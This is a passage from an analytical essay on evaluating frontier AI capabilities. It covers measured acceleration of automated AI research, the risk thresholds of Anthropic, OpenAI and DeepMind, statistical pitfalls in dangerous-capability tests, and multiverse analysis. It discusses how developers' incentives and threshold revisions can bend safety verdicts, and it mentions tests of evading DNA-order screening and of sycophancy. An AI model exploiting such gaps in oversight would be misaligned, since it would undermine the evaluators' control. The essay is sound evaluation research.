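This is useful evidence against the claim that models could already replace a research team. But the comparison was with a single invention that had worked well enough to publish. Most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail and go unpublished. To find out whether the models were worse than typical researchers, Epoch AI would have to give people the same problem and budget and count all their attempts, including the failures.

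*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a similar result from another kind of test. Agents got six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may grade an approach harshly if it differs from their own. Still, both this result and Epoch AI's suggest that models are weaker when a task has no score to improve.

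Neither result rules out a dangerous acceleration. The tests are hard, so a model's failure on them provides little reassurance. A model that never has an original idea could still greatly speed up AI research by running ten times as many of other people's experiments.

### OpenAI's record of its own tasks

OpenAI could avoid inventing tasks by counting how often its agents succeed at real ones. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. A November sequel reported that agents had completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March.

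The 46% average hides large differences between kinds of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. If these were the only two kinds of task, a mix of 39% monitoring and 61% inference code would produce that average. Reversing the two shares would raise it to 58%, although the agents would be no better.

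The human time is held within a fixed range, but the mix of tasks can change because researchers choose what to give agents and learn from experience. If they stop assigning work that agents get wrong, the success rate will rise without any improvement in the model, and if they become more ambitious, the rate will understate the improvement. OpenAI says that agents are taking on more complex tasks, which suggests that the second effect may be stronger, but giving each new model the same sample of old tasks would be a better way to tell.

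The success rate also leaves out work that nobody delegated and doesn't measure how much the finished tasks contributed to research. OpenAI cautions that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR tried to measure that overall progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

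The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that scores on the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

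The choice of models and dates matters too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figure as 1.4 when models from all developers are included. One explanation METR considered is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low; another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, as Brinsa notes, which could make the later increase look larger. For example, if progress normally ran at 10 points a year but fell to 8 in the comparison period, a new rate of 16 would be double the comparison rate but only 1.6 times the normal rate.

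METR's study comes closest to measuring what people worry about, but it is also the hardest to check. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could not try the unreleased models itself, and its judgement that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration rests partly on evidence that readers can't see. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. AP (2026) opened its story without this qualification, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

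In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster at their work. This can be consistent with overall progress only doubling. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that better software is only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. Software would therefore have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding those improvements takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find.

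The match with the poll is weaker evidence than it looks, because the squaring depends on an assumption about how much computing power matters and staff answered the poll with emoji. But the calculation explains why a test of individual tasks can show a huge gain while overall progress rises much less.

### Who gains from which answer

A developer can gain from a low result, since a finding that a model is dangerous may lead to expensive safeguards or a delayed release. The best evidence of this pressure comes from Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the company's research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, who relies on METR's account, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and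 thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered because a doubling was close to the point where Anthropic had promised to treat AI research as dramatically accelerated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. None of this shows that Anthropic chose its tasks or its wording to get a low reading. According to the private report, the central estimate was also more likely to be too high than too low. Cotra notes that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it disclosed that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

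Developers can also gain from a high score, because capable models attract customers and investors. Tom's Hardware reported that, days after filing to go public, Anthropic published impressive figures on its own use of AI, including a 76% success rate on its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks. Nobody had audited the figures. The timing is only circumstantial evidence, but it shows that a company's interests can differ between a product launch and a risk report.

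Evaluators have their own interests. Many took up the work because they worry about AI, and an alarming result may bring attention and donations. There is some evidence on whether this biased METR, and most of it is against such a bias. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it did accept free use of Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found. In 2025 METR also published a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, a result that made AI look less powerful than the programmers believed.

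None of the studies of biology or AI research described here contains evidence that a funder, or an evaluator's fears, influenced the choice of tasks. That is weak reassurance, because such influence would seldom leave a record. It would probably affect which capabilities people choose to test more than how they mark the answers.

An evaluator that depends on a company for access also has a reason to be gentle with it. In METR's case, there is some evidence against this too, because METR criticized Anthropic's February report in May, and Anthropic let it examine far more data in August.

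## Setting the threshold

Anthropic estimated that its models' rate of improvement had increased by a factor of just under two, close to the threshold at which it had promised to treat AI research as dramatically accelerated. If the threshold had been three, few people would have argued about the estimate. A test score can't show where a threshold belongs, so somebody has to choose it. Examination boards were setting thresholds for schools and professional licences long before AI companies existed.

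### Picturing a barely competent person

A common method for setting a cut score is named after William Angoff, a psychologist at ETS, who described it in 1971. A board recruits judges who know the subject or profession. Each judge imagines a barely competent candidate and estimates the chance that this person would answer each item correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the candidate's expected score, and the board averages these sums across judges to get the cut score.

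On a test of five items, a judge might estimate 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The estimates add up to 3, so the cut score is 3 out of 5.

The cut score depends on the candidate each judge imagines. Suppose a judge pictures a slightly stronger beginner and raises every estimate by 0.1. The total becomes 3.5, so the board must choose between 3 and 4. If the original estimates are right, a barely competent person has a 70% chance of scoring at least 3 but only a 31% chance of scoring at least 4. On a test of 100 items, the same shift would move the cut score by ten marks. If candidates average 70 marks with a standard deviation of 10, raising the cut score from 60 to 70 increases the failure rate from about 16% to 50%.

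Judges who think standards have slipped tend to picture a stronger beginner, as do specialists who have forgotten what beginners are like. Adding more judges averages out individual quirks but not a shared expectation. Many boards therefore show the judges how real candidates did on each item and let them revise their estimates. This corrects some bad estimates, but it also moves the cut score towards the failure rate people are used to.

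Licensing boards can check a passing score against real people by asking supervisors which new nurses are barely good enough and seeing how those nurses score. AI evaluators can't check a danger threshold this way, because nobody knows of a model that is just dangerous enough to cross it.

### The dispute over "proficient"

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of American students, reports how many reach each of three achievement levels: Basic, Proficient and Advanced. A governing board sets the levels. Congress had asked the board to identify "appropriate achievement goals". According to Education Next's *It Felt Like Guerrilla Warfare*, a Senate staffer later called that wording "deliberately ambiguous", because nobody was sure how to express the task.

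The board used a version of Angoff's method for the 1992 levels. The National Academy of Education, which had called for clear performance levels, then compared the results with other measures of what students could do. Education Week (1993) reported that, in all but one case, more students reached the levels on the other measure than on NAEP. The academy's researchers concluded that the board had set the levels unreasonably high, and urged it to drop the method. Mark Musick of the governing board and other testing experts replied that the method was widely used and that the researchers had ignored some of the data supporting it.

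A review for Congress reached a similar verdict five years later, calling the process "fundamentally flawed" and the levels often too rigorous, according to Education Week (1998). The reviewers also found the judges' task confusing and their estimates inconsistent between types of question. The inconsistency is a more serious problem than the rigor of the levels. If the judges all had the same imaginary student in mind, their estimates for multiple-choice questions and for written answers should have implied about the same level of ability.

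The education historian Diane Ravitch, a former member of the board, thinks no method could fix this. In *The Letter I Wrote About Changing NAEP Achievement Levels* (2018), she argues that the levels are arbitrary because they rest on laypeople's "best judgment". The board kept the levels. After another evaluation, in 2016, it set out to revise its policy and schedule regular reviews (National Assessment Governing Board, *Discussion of Proposed Revised Policy Statement on NAEP Achievement Level Setting*, 2018).

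Ravitch is right that there is no correct line for a procedure to discover. But the board can defend a high line as a goal, which is what Congress asked for, and then a low success rate doesn't show that the line is wrong. Much of the trouble comes from the name "Proficient", which many people take to mean "at grade level". The researcher Tom Loveless calls that reading "bogus" in an article quoted in *Tom Loveless Why NAEP Proficient Is a High Standard* (Ravitch, 2023). Someone who expects schools to be failing can therefore mislead people by accurately quoting the share of students below Proficient.

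Where the line is set also affects how much progress people see. If every student's score improves by a tenth of a standard deviation, the share scoring above the old average rises by 4 percentage points, while the share scoring above a line 1.5 standard deviations higher rises by only 1.4 points.

### How AI companies word their thresholds

AI companies describe their thresholds in terms of what a model could do in the world. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

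The policy contains no test score for either. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was more specific and relied on evaluations chosen beforehand, with a sixfold margin to give warning well before a model became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these with a requirement to make the case that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold. It argued that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that it had already changed the tasks specified for one test, and that its tests in another area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin.

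These are fair reasons, because a fixed test eventually saturates. But the change also lets the company decide which results matter most after it has seen them. The chief executive and one other officer make the final decision.

OpenAI also has two levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. Under *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, a model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development. An internal group of company leaders advises on the safeguards. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests.

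Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced them and planned "early warning evaluations" to raise an alert as a model approached one. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a broader assessment that ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), came out in April. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that version, calls it an improvement but concludes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

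All three companies therefore publish a threshold described in words beforehand and mostly leave their own staff to decide which test results meet it, whereas an Angoff judge has to write down a number for every item.

### Acting on doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, which it had not required for earlier models. It had run about ten kinds of test, including trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, long virology tasks and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out the capability that would require ASL-3. Anthropic did not claim that the model had this capability, and its *Claude 4.1 System Card* calls the safeguards a "precautionary measure".

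Anthropic set the wording of the threshold and the rule for doubtful cases before it released the model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of the time let a model keep the weaker safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Nobody had defined how far that was. But the company decided the question against its own commercial interest, so there is little reason to suspect its judgement.

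Eight days before the release, Anthropic revised its policy so that the stricter ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not from the few employees who could steal the model. That is plausible, but the timing shows that a company can leave a threshold unchanged and still reduce what it must do when a model crosses it.

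OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026 about Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. After a few days of evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

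OpenAI had published the threshold earlier, but the announcement gave no score, and "many" could mean five systems or five hundred. This vagueness would have mattered much more if OpenAI had waited for proof, but doubt was enough to trigger the precautions.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been harder to apply. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would have liked. Its task-based tests were close to saturation, so it relied partly on surveys of its own staff.

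Staff know more about whether a model can do their work than any benchmark can measure. But they also have opinions about the company, and perhaps shares in it, which can bias their answers. The people who choose the respondents and write the questions have opinions too. Checking the answers on only one side can add another bias. Suppose 5 of 20 researchers say that a model could replace a junior colleague, and the company contacts those five to make sure they understood the question. Two of them withdraw their answer, so the total falls to three. Some of the 15 who said no may have misunderstood as well, but nobody contacted them, so the follow-up could only lower the total.

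A survey also can't show whether the threshold has been crossed until the company decides what would count as crossing it. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February, referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. Staff later estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster, which would be far over the threshold if it referred to productivity.

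Anthropic revised the threshold again on July 8. Under the revised wording, AI must double the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise be, and progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Suppose Anthropic's models improved by 10 points a year before AI helped with research, and would now improve by only 5 without AI's help because the easy ideas have run out. If they still improve by 10 with AI's help, AI has doubled the rate of progress, but meeting the threshold would take 20 points a year.

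Anthropic's reason is sensible. The threshold is meant to catch research that keeps accelerating, and a steady rate may continue unchanged. But the revision also made the threshold harder to reach, about a month before the risk report put the estimate just below two. The policy doesn't show what estimates the company already had in July. Anthropic published the change and the reason, so readers can apply the other definition themselves.

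In September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling caused by AI and described outside testing as consistent with that finding. The testing supports the conclusion less firmly than a reader might assume. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten working days, tested its capabilities on five tasks, and stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

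### The two biological thresholds

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, CB-1. Expectations had little room to influence this decision, because Anthropic had already applied the threshold to similar models and nobody would expect a newer, about equally capable model to fall below it.

The higher threshold, CB-2, has needed much more judgement. Until May 2026 its wording focused on whether a model could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. In what it called a clarification, Anthropic then changed this to the current test of whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists.

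The change looks more important given Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5. Its system card, *Claude Fable 5*, puts the model below CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That sounds closer to the old wording than to the new one, though it doesn't prove that the model would have crossed the old threshold, which also concerned novel weapons. But a model can help a team of experts without being able to replace the best expert they could hire.

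There are good arguments for the new wording. Almost any capable model, or even a good search engine, helps experts to some extent, so a threshold based on help alone also requires deciding how much is too much. Replacing a rare specialist is closer to what would make a new kind of attack possible. Evaluators who accept these arguments should still ask for old and new models to be judged under both wordings, so that a change of definition isn't mistaken for a finding about the models.

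Anthropic reached similar verdicts on later models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says the company held its judgement on that model "with some uncertainty". Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 partly because it shared several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Judging a model by weaknesses found in an earlier one is a modest safeguard, because the company can't invent them after seeing the new results. The safeguard would be stronger if Anthropic also said which weaknesses a model must overcome to count as CB-2.

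Doubt therefore had different effects at the two thresholds. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a capability, but it kept Mythos 5 and 5.1 below the higher threshold even though it was also unsure about them. The practical difference was smaller than the labels might lead readers to expect. For a CB-2 model, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, and it released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already given the public Fable models. The label probably affects what governments and the public believe about the model more than it affects the safeguards.

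In November Anthropic also judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would detect a step change in advance (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). He was less satisfied, in a section titled "We Are Being Gaslit Here", with the company's account of automated research.

His doubt about biology applies to any early warning. An alarm set 10 points below the danger level works if models improve by 5 points between tests, but a model that improves by 20 points can pass both levels before it is tested again. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed near zero through several models and then rose by tens of points within months. Progress in biology may not follow the same pattern as progress on puzzle games, but the verdict on Mythos 5.2 could be right and still give little assurance about the next model.

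### Ten tasks and a limit of 50%

A company that did fix a score in advance would still have to allow for luck. Suppose it decides that a model is dangerous if it can do at least 50% of a certain kind of task, and clears the model if it solves four or fewer of ten such tasks. A model whose true success rate is 60% is over the limit, but the company will clear it about one time in six (16.6%).

Retesting can make this worse. If the company retests with ten new tasks only after an alarming result, the chance of clearing the same model rises from 17% to about 30%. The company may have a good reason for each retest, such as a bug in one of the tasks.

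Using 100 tasks and clearing the model if it solves 49 or fewer would cut the chance of this mistake to less than 2%, provided the tasks are independent. A hundred variations on ten problems are not much better than the ten problems, and realistic tests of dangerous skills are expensive to build.

The company could instead lower the threshold and clear only models that solve three or fewer of the ten tasks. It would then wrongly clear the 60% model only about 5% of the time. But 62% of the time, it would also restrict a model whose true rate is 40%, which is under the limit. A small test can't make both mistakes rare, so the company has to decide which one it would rather risk.

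### Who has to prove what

People often make that decision without noticing, by choosing what happens when the evidence is unclear. One company might clear a model unless the test shows that its true success rate is above 50%. Another might clear it only if the test shows that the rate is below 50%. If both accept a 5% risk of error when the true rate is exactly 50%, the first company needs at least nine successes in ten attempts to restrict the model, and the second needs at most one to clear it. Any score from two to eight is inconclusive, so the first company would clear the model and the second would restrict it.

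The table gives the chance that each company clears a model, alongside the simple rule of clearing it at four or fewer:

| True success rate | Simple rule | Cleared unless shown to be over the limit | Cleared only if shown to be under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | Over 99% | 38% |
| 40% | 63% | Over 99% | 5% |
| 60% | 17% | 95% | Under 1% |
| 80% | 1% | 62% | Under 1% |

For the models at 40% and 60%, the two companies will nearly always reach opposite decisions from the same ten answers. Their staff might agree on the tasks, the marking and the 50% limit and never realize that the default had determined the outcome. Someone who expects models to be harmless will naturally ask for proof that they are dangerous, and vice versa.

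The sensible default depends on what each mistake would cost. If clearing a dangerous model is *c* times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the company should restrict a model whenever the chance that it is dangerous is above

1 / (1 + c)

If *c* is 9, the company should restrict a model when the chance that it is dangerous is above 10%. In the earlier comparison of easy and hard tests, a model that had a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing still had a 15% chance after failing the hard test, so the company should restrict it. Failing the easy test left a 3% chance, so the company could clear it. If *c* were 4, the limit would be 20%, and the company could clear the model in either case. People will disagree about *c*, especially when the harm could be an epidemic, but a company can write down its own figure before it runs the test.

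## Testing whether a result depends on the evaluator's choices

A company that writes down the cost of each mistake before a test can't later adjust that figure to suit the result. Evaluators can take the same precaution by fixing the task selection, weights and marking in advance. Those choices may still be wrong, so an evaluator also needs to check how much the result would change if someone else had made them.

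A designer can follow these steps before publishing, and a sceptical reader can repeat most of the calculations afterwards if the designer releases enough data:

1. Write down the expected result, the selection rule and the main analysis before testing any model.
2. List the other choices that a reasonable critic could defend at each step.
3. Recalculate the result under every combination of those choices.
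4. Leave out one family of tasks at a time.
5. Ask people who expect different results to choose some of the tasks.
6. Release the result for every item.

### Writing the plan first

A useful plan includes the expected score and a selection rule that someone else could apply to the same item pool. If an evaluator forecast 30% and the model got 60%, readers will know to ask whether anyone checked the failures as carefully as the passes.

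Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, show why the timing of analysis choices matters. They gave AI agents the same data and question but assigned them opposing beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, seeing the results as it went, and then reported one of the 100. The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap grew as the agents decided what to try next, and grew further when they chose which result to report.

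Readers would have had trouble noticing this. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field read summaries of 40 of the reported analyses, and for 31 of them, most reviewers found no major error. An agent told to hold a belief may follow it more closely than a person would, but on immigration the gap between the agents was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views.

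Registered plans often need changing. For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered a plan to test whether models' safety scores change inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools or splits up its work. Gringras then realized that the questions meant to test sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) tested factual knowledge instead. Gringras added a proper sycophancy test and a sixth model, changed the main statistical method, and published a log of the changes. This was better than keeping a faulty plan, and the log lets readers see which decisions came late.

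### Eight results from one test

Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model's programming score is over a threshold. The model attempts 100 tasks of two kinds, and a program can mark 60 of them:

| Kind of task | Solved, all tasks | Solved, tasks a program can mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 42 of 60 (70%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| Software design | 14 of 40 (35%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

A critic could defend using all the tasks or only those a program can mark, counting every task equally or giving the two kinds equal weight, and setting the threshold at 50% or 60%. That makes eight results:

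| Tasks used | Weighting | Score | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Tasks equal | 56% | Over | Under |
| All | Kinds equal | 52.5% | Over | Under |
| Program-marked | Tasks equal | 70% | Over | Over |
| Program-marked | Kinds equal | 62% | Over | Over |

If the company's plan specified all the tasks, equal weight for the two kinds and a threshold of 60%, its main result is 52.5%, below the threshold. It should report that first and then add that the alternatives gave scores of up to 70%. The model would exceed the threshold if the company used only program-marked tasks or lowered the threshold to 50%. The choice of weighting never changes the verdict, so the two sides can stop arguing about it and discuss whether design tasks that need a human marker belong in the test.

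Six of the eight results are over the threshold, but that share depends on which alternatives the company lists, so it doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that the model is dangerous. Adding a threshold of 40%, for example, would make it ten out of twelve. Each score also has sampling error. The 62% score has a standard error of about 8.5 points because half its weight is on only ten design tasks.

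### Larger sets of alternatives

Statisticians call this method multiverse analysis. A specification curve shows the results in order from lowest to highest. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) draws these curves for ten published papers and marks under each curve the three choices that most often overturned the paper's result. AI evaluators could usefully do the same, because a range of scores alone doesn't show which choice caused it.

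The number of combinations grows quickly. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) covers 1,488 setups for a single type of task. Gringras listed 29 choices, which would give more than 500 million combinations even with two options each. Gringras therefore varied three choices in the main set of 18 analyses and nine in a broader set of 384.

The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts and combines the answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points on average, and the effect was significant in all 18 analyses. Another scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize the first. It lowered measured safety by 0.8 points in the main analysis, but 74.2% of the analyses in the broader set found a significant improvement. A reader who saw only one analysis of this second scaffold could have concluded either that it lowered safety or that it improved it.

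Evaluators need to know how much a result varies when they repeat an evaluation unchanged, as well as how much it varies with their choices, such as the instructions they give a judge. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the same 500 prompts, using eight sets of instructions. GPT-4.1 mini scored about 53 or 54 out of 100 under the four sets that asked the judge to reason first, and just under 50 under the four that asked only for a verdict. A score of 50 is a draw, so GPT-4.1 mini led only when the judge was asked to reason first.

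Yorke also reran every setup unchanged. Repeating the default setup moved the overall score by only about one point but changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts. Without the repeats, Yorke might have attributed all the changes in individual verdicts to the instructions.

A report should also distinguish results that passed a check from results that could not be checked. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) uses colours for this. Green means that a model's rank is stable when either the datasets or the ranking method changes. Yellow means that the rank is stable across ranking methods, but there are too few datasets to test whether changing them affects it.

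### Leaving out one part at a time

Leaving out each part of a test in turn is easy to do and explain. In the example of the 100 programming tasks, the model scores 70% without the design tasks and 35% without the bug fixes, so the total is a poor measure of either skill. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) goes further by ranking seven models on one programming language at a time. The same two models came top in every language, but the order of the other five changed.

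Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, report an unusually stable ranking. They ranked 13 models by their average score on nine measures of how well the models used financial data tools. They then left out each measure in turn, gave groups of measures equal weight, and replaced the average with the median. The same three models stayed at the top every time, and no change to the scoring swapped more than one pair of neighbouring models.

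Those changes were fairly small, however, since dropping one of nine measures raises the weight of each of the others only from 11.1% to 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by 0.788 to 0.737 overall, but on the two measures that grade the final answer, both models had the same total, 5.99 out of 10. These scores therefore give a customer who cares only about the answer no reason to prefer Opus.

Changing the judge had slightly more effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had marked six of the nine measures, came second. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked them instead, Sonnet fell to third, though only by 0.003. The ranking still deserves more trust than one that nobody has tested this way.

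### When adding tasks does not help

Evaluators often respond to doubts about a benchmark by adding tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied when this makes a ranking of AI agents more reliable. An agent is a model working through a scaffold, and some models do better with one scaffold than with another. In simplified notation, the reliability of a ranking of the models themselves is

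M / (M + S/a + T/n + E/(an))

where M is how much the models differ in general, S is how much their relative performance depends on the scaffold, T is how much it depends on the task, and E is leftover noise. The number of scaffolds is a and the number of tasks is n. More tasks shrink the last two terms but leave S/a unchanged.

Suppose M, S and T are all 1, E is 3, and each model attempts 50 tasks with each of two scaffolds. The reliability is 0.65, and unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67. Running 25 tasks with each of four scaffolds also takes 100 runs per model, but raises the reliability to 0.76.

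Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Reliability was at least 0.94 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models alone. Adding unlimited similar tasks to a benchmark would raise its reliability for ranking models by at most about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of taking them all from one, would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

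Six of the nine benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds, so the individual figures are rough. But the main point follows from the formula and applies to other choices too. If a ranking depends on a certain kind of scaffold or task, adding more of that kind shrinks the error bars without testing the dependence.

### Letting other people choose

An evaluator's list of alternatives still comes from one person or team. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) recruited 29 teams to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. All the teams used the same data, but each chose its own method of analysis. Their estimates of the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for the lightest-skinned. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not.

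The full range overstates the disagreement. The two highest estimates were very imprecise, 22 of the 29 lay between 1.10 and 1.48, and no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. But the teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and neither their prior beliefs nor their expertise readily explained the spread. Honest analysts can therefore reach different answers even when they don't favour a particular one.

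This seems to conflict with the experiment by Miao and colleagues, in which beliefs mattered a lot. They probably mattered there because the agents could search through 100 results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) similarly reports that searching for a result shifts conclusions far more than prior beliefs do.

Silberzahn and colleagues also had the teams criticize one another's methods before any team saw the others' results. Benchmark makers could do the same by circulating their task list for criticism before they run any models.

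A simple version for AI evaluations needs only two people, one who expects a high score and one who expects a low score. They agree on what the evaluation should measure and how answers will be marked. Each then chooses 50 tasks without seeing any model's answers and predicts the score on both sets. Each can veto a few of the other's tasks as unfair, which discourages extreme choices. The evaluator reports the scores on the two sets separately.

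If the model scores 48% on one set and 53% on the other, it hardly matters which of the two people chose the tasks. If it scores 35% and 65%, chance is an unlikely explanation, since the difference has a standard error of about 10 points. The two can then compare their tasks to find out what they disagree about. None of the AI benchmark makers discussed so far reports choosing tasks this way, so the method's value in practice is unproven.

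Evaluators who can't recruit opponents can still use a computer to vary the mix of tasks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes 100 simulations with four ways of drawing 1,000 questions from a large pool. One of the four ways copied the mix of questions on a popular chatbot leaderboard. Changing the mix could change which of two models ranked higher.

### Releasing the result for every item

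Readers can repeat these calculations only if they know which items each model passed. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish the items, the test conditions, the models' responses and the scores. Its collection, OpenEval, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

One example from the collection is a test of simple deduction. In a typical item, the model reads that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must name what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the items by which models tended to pass them, the groups closely matched the correct answers. In one group every correct answer was "sheep", in another nearly all were "wolf", and in the last almost all were "mouse" or "cat". The scores therefore partly reflected which animals a model tended to name, which nobody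 could have seen from the totals.

The main objection to publishing the items is that developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. But according to the paper, a public list helps developers remove the items from their training data. Evaluators can also keep some items private, give access only to verified researchers, or delay publication.

The public list helps only if developers want to avoid the items, so the other safeguards matter more. One compromise is to publish each item's family, source and marks immediately, and its text later. Readers could then reweight the test and drop families without seeing any questions, although they couldn't find a wrong answer key until the text was published. The extra work should be modest for a single release because the evaluation has already produced the responses.

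### Assumptions that every alternative shares

*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) defines a multiverse as a finite set of analyses, usually listed in advance, that all estimate the same quantity. If every analysis on the list contains the same error, their results can all be wrong even when they agree perfectly.

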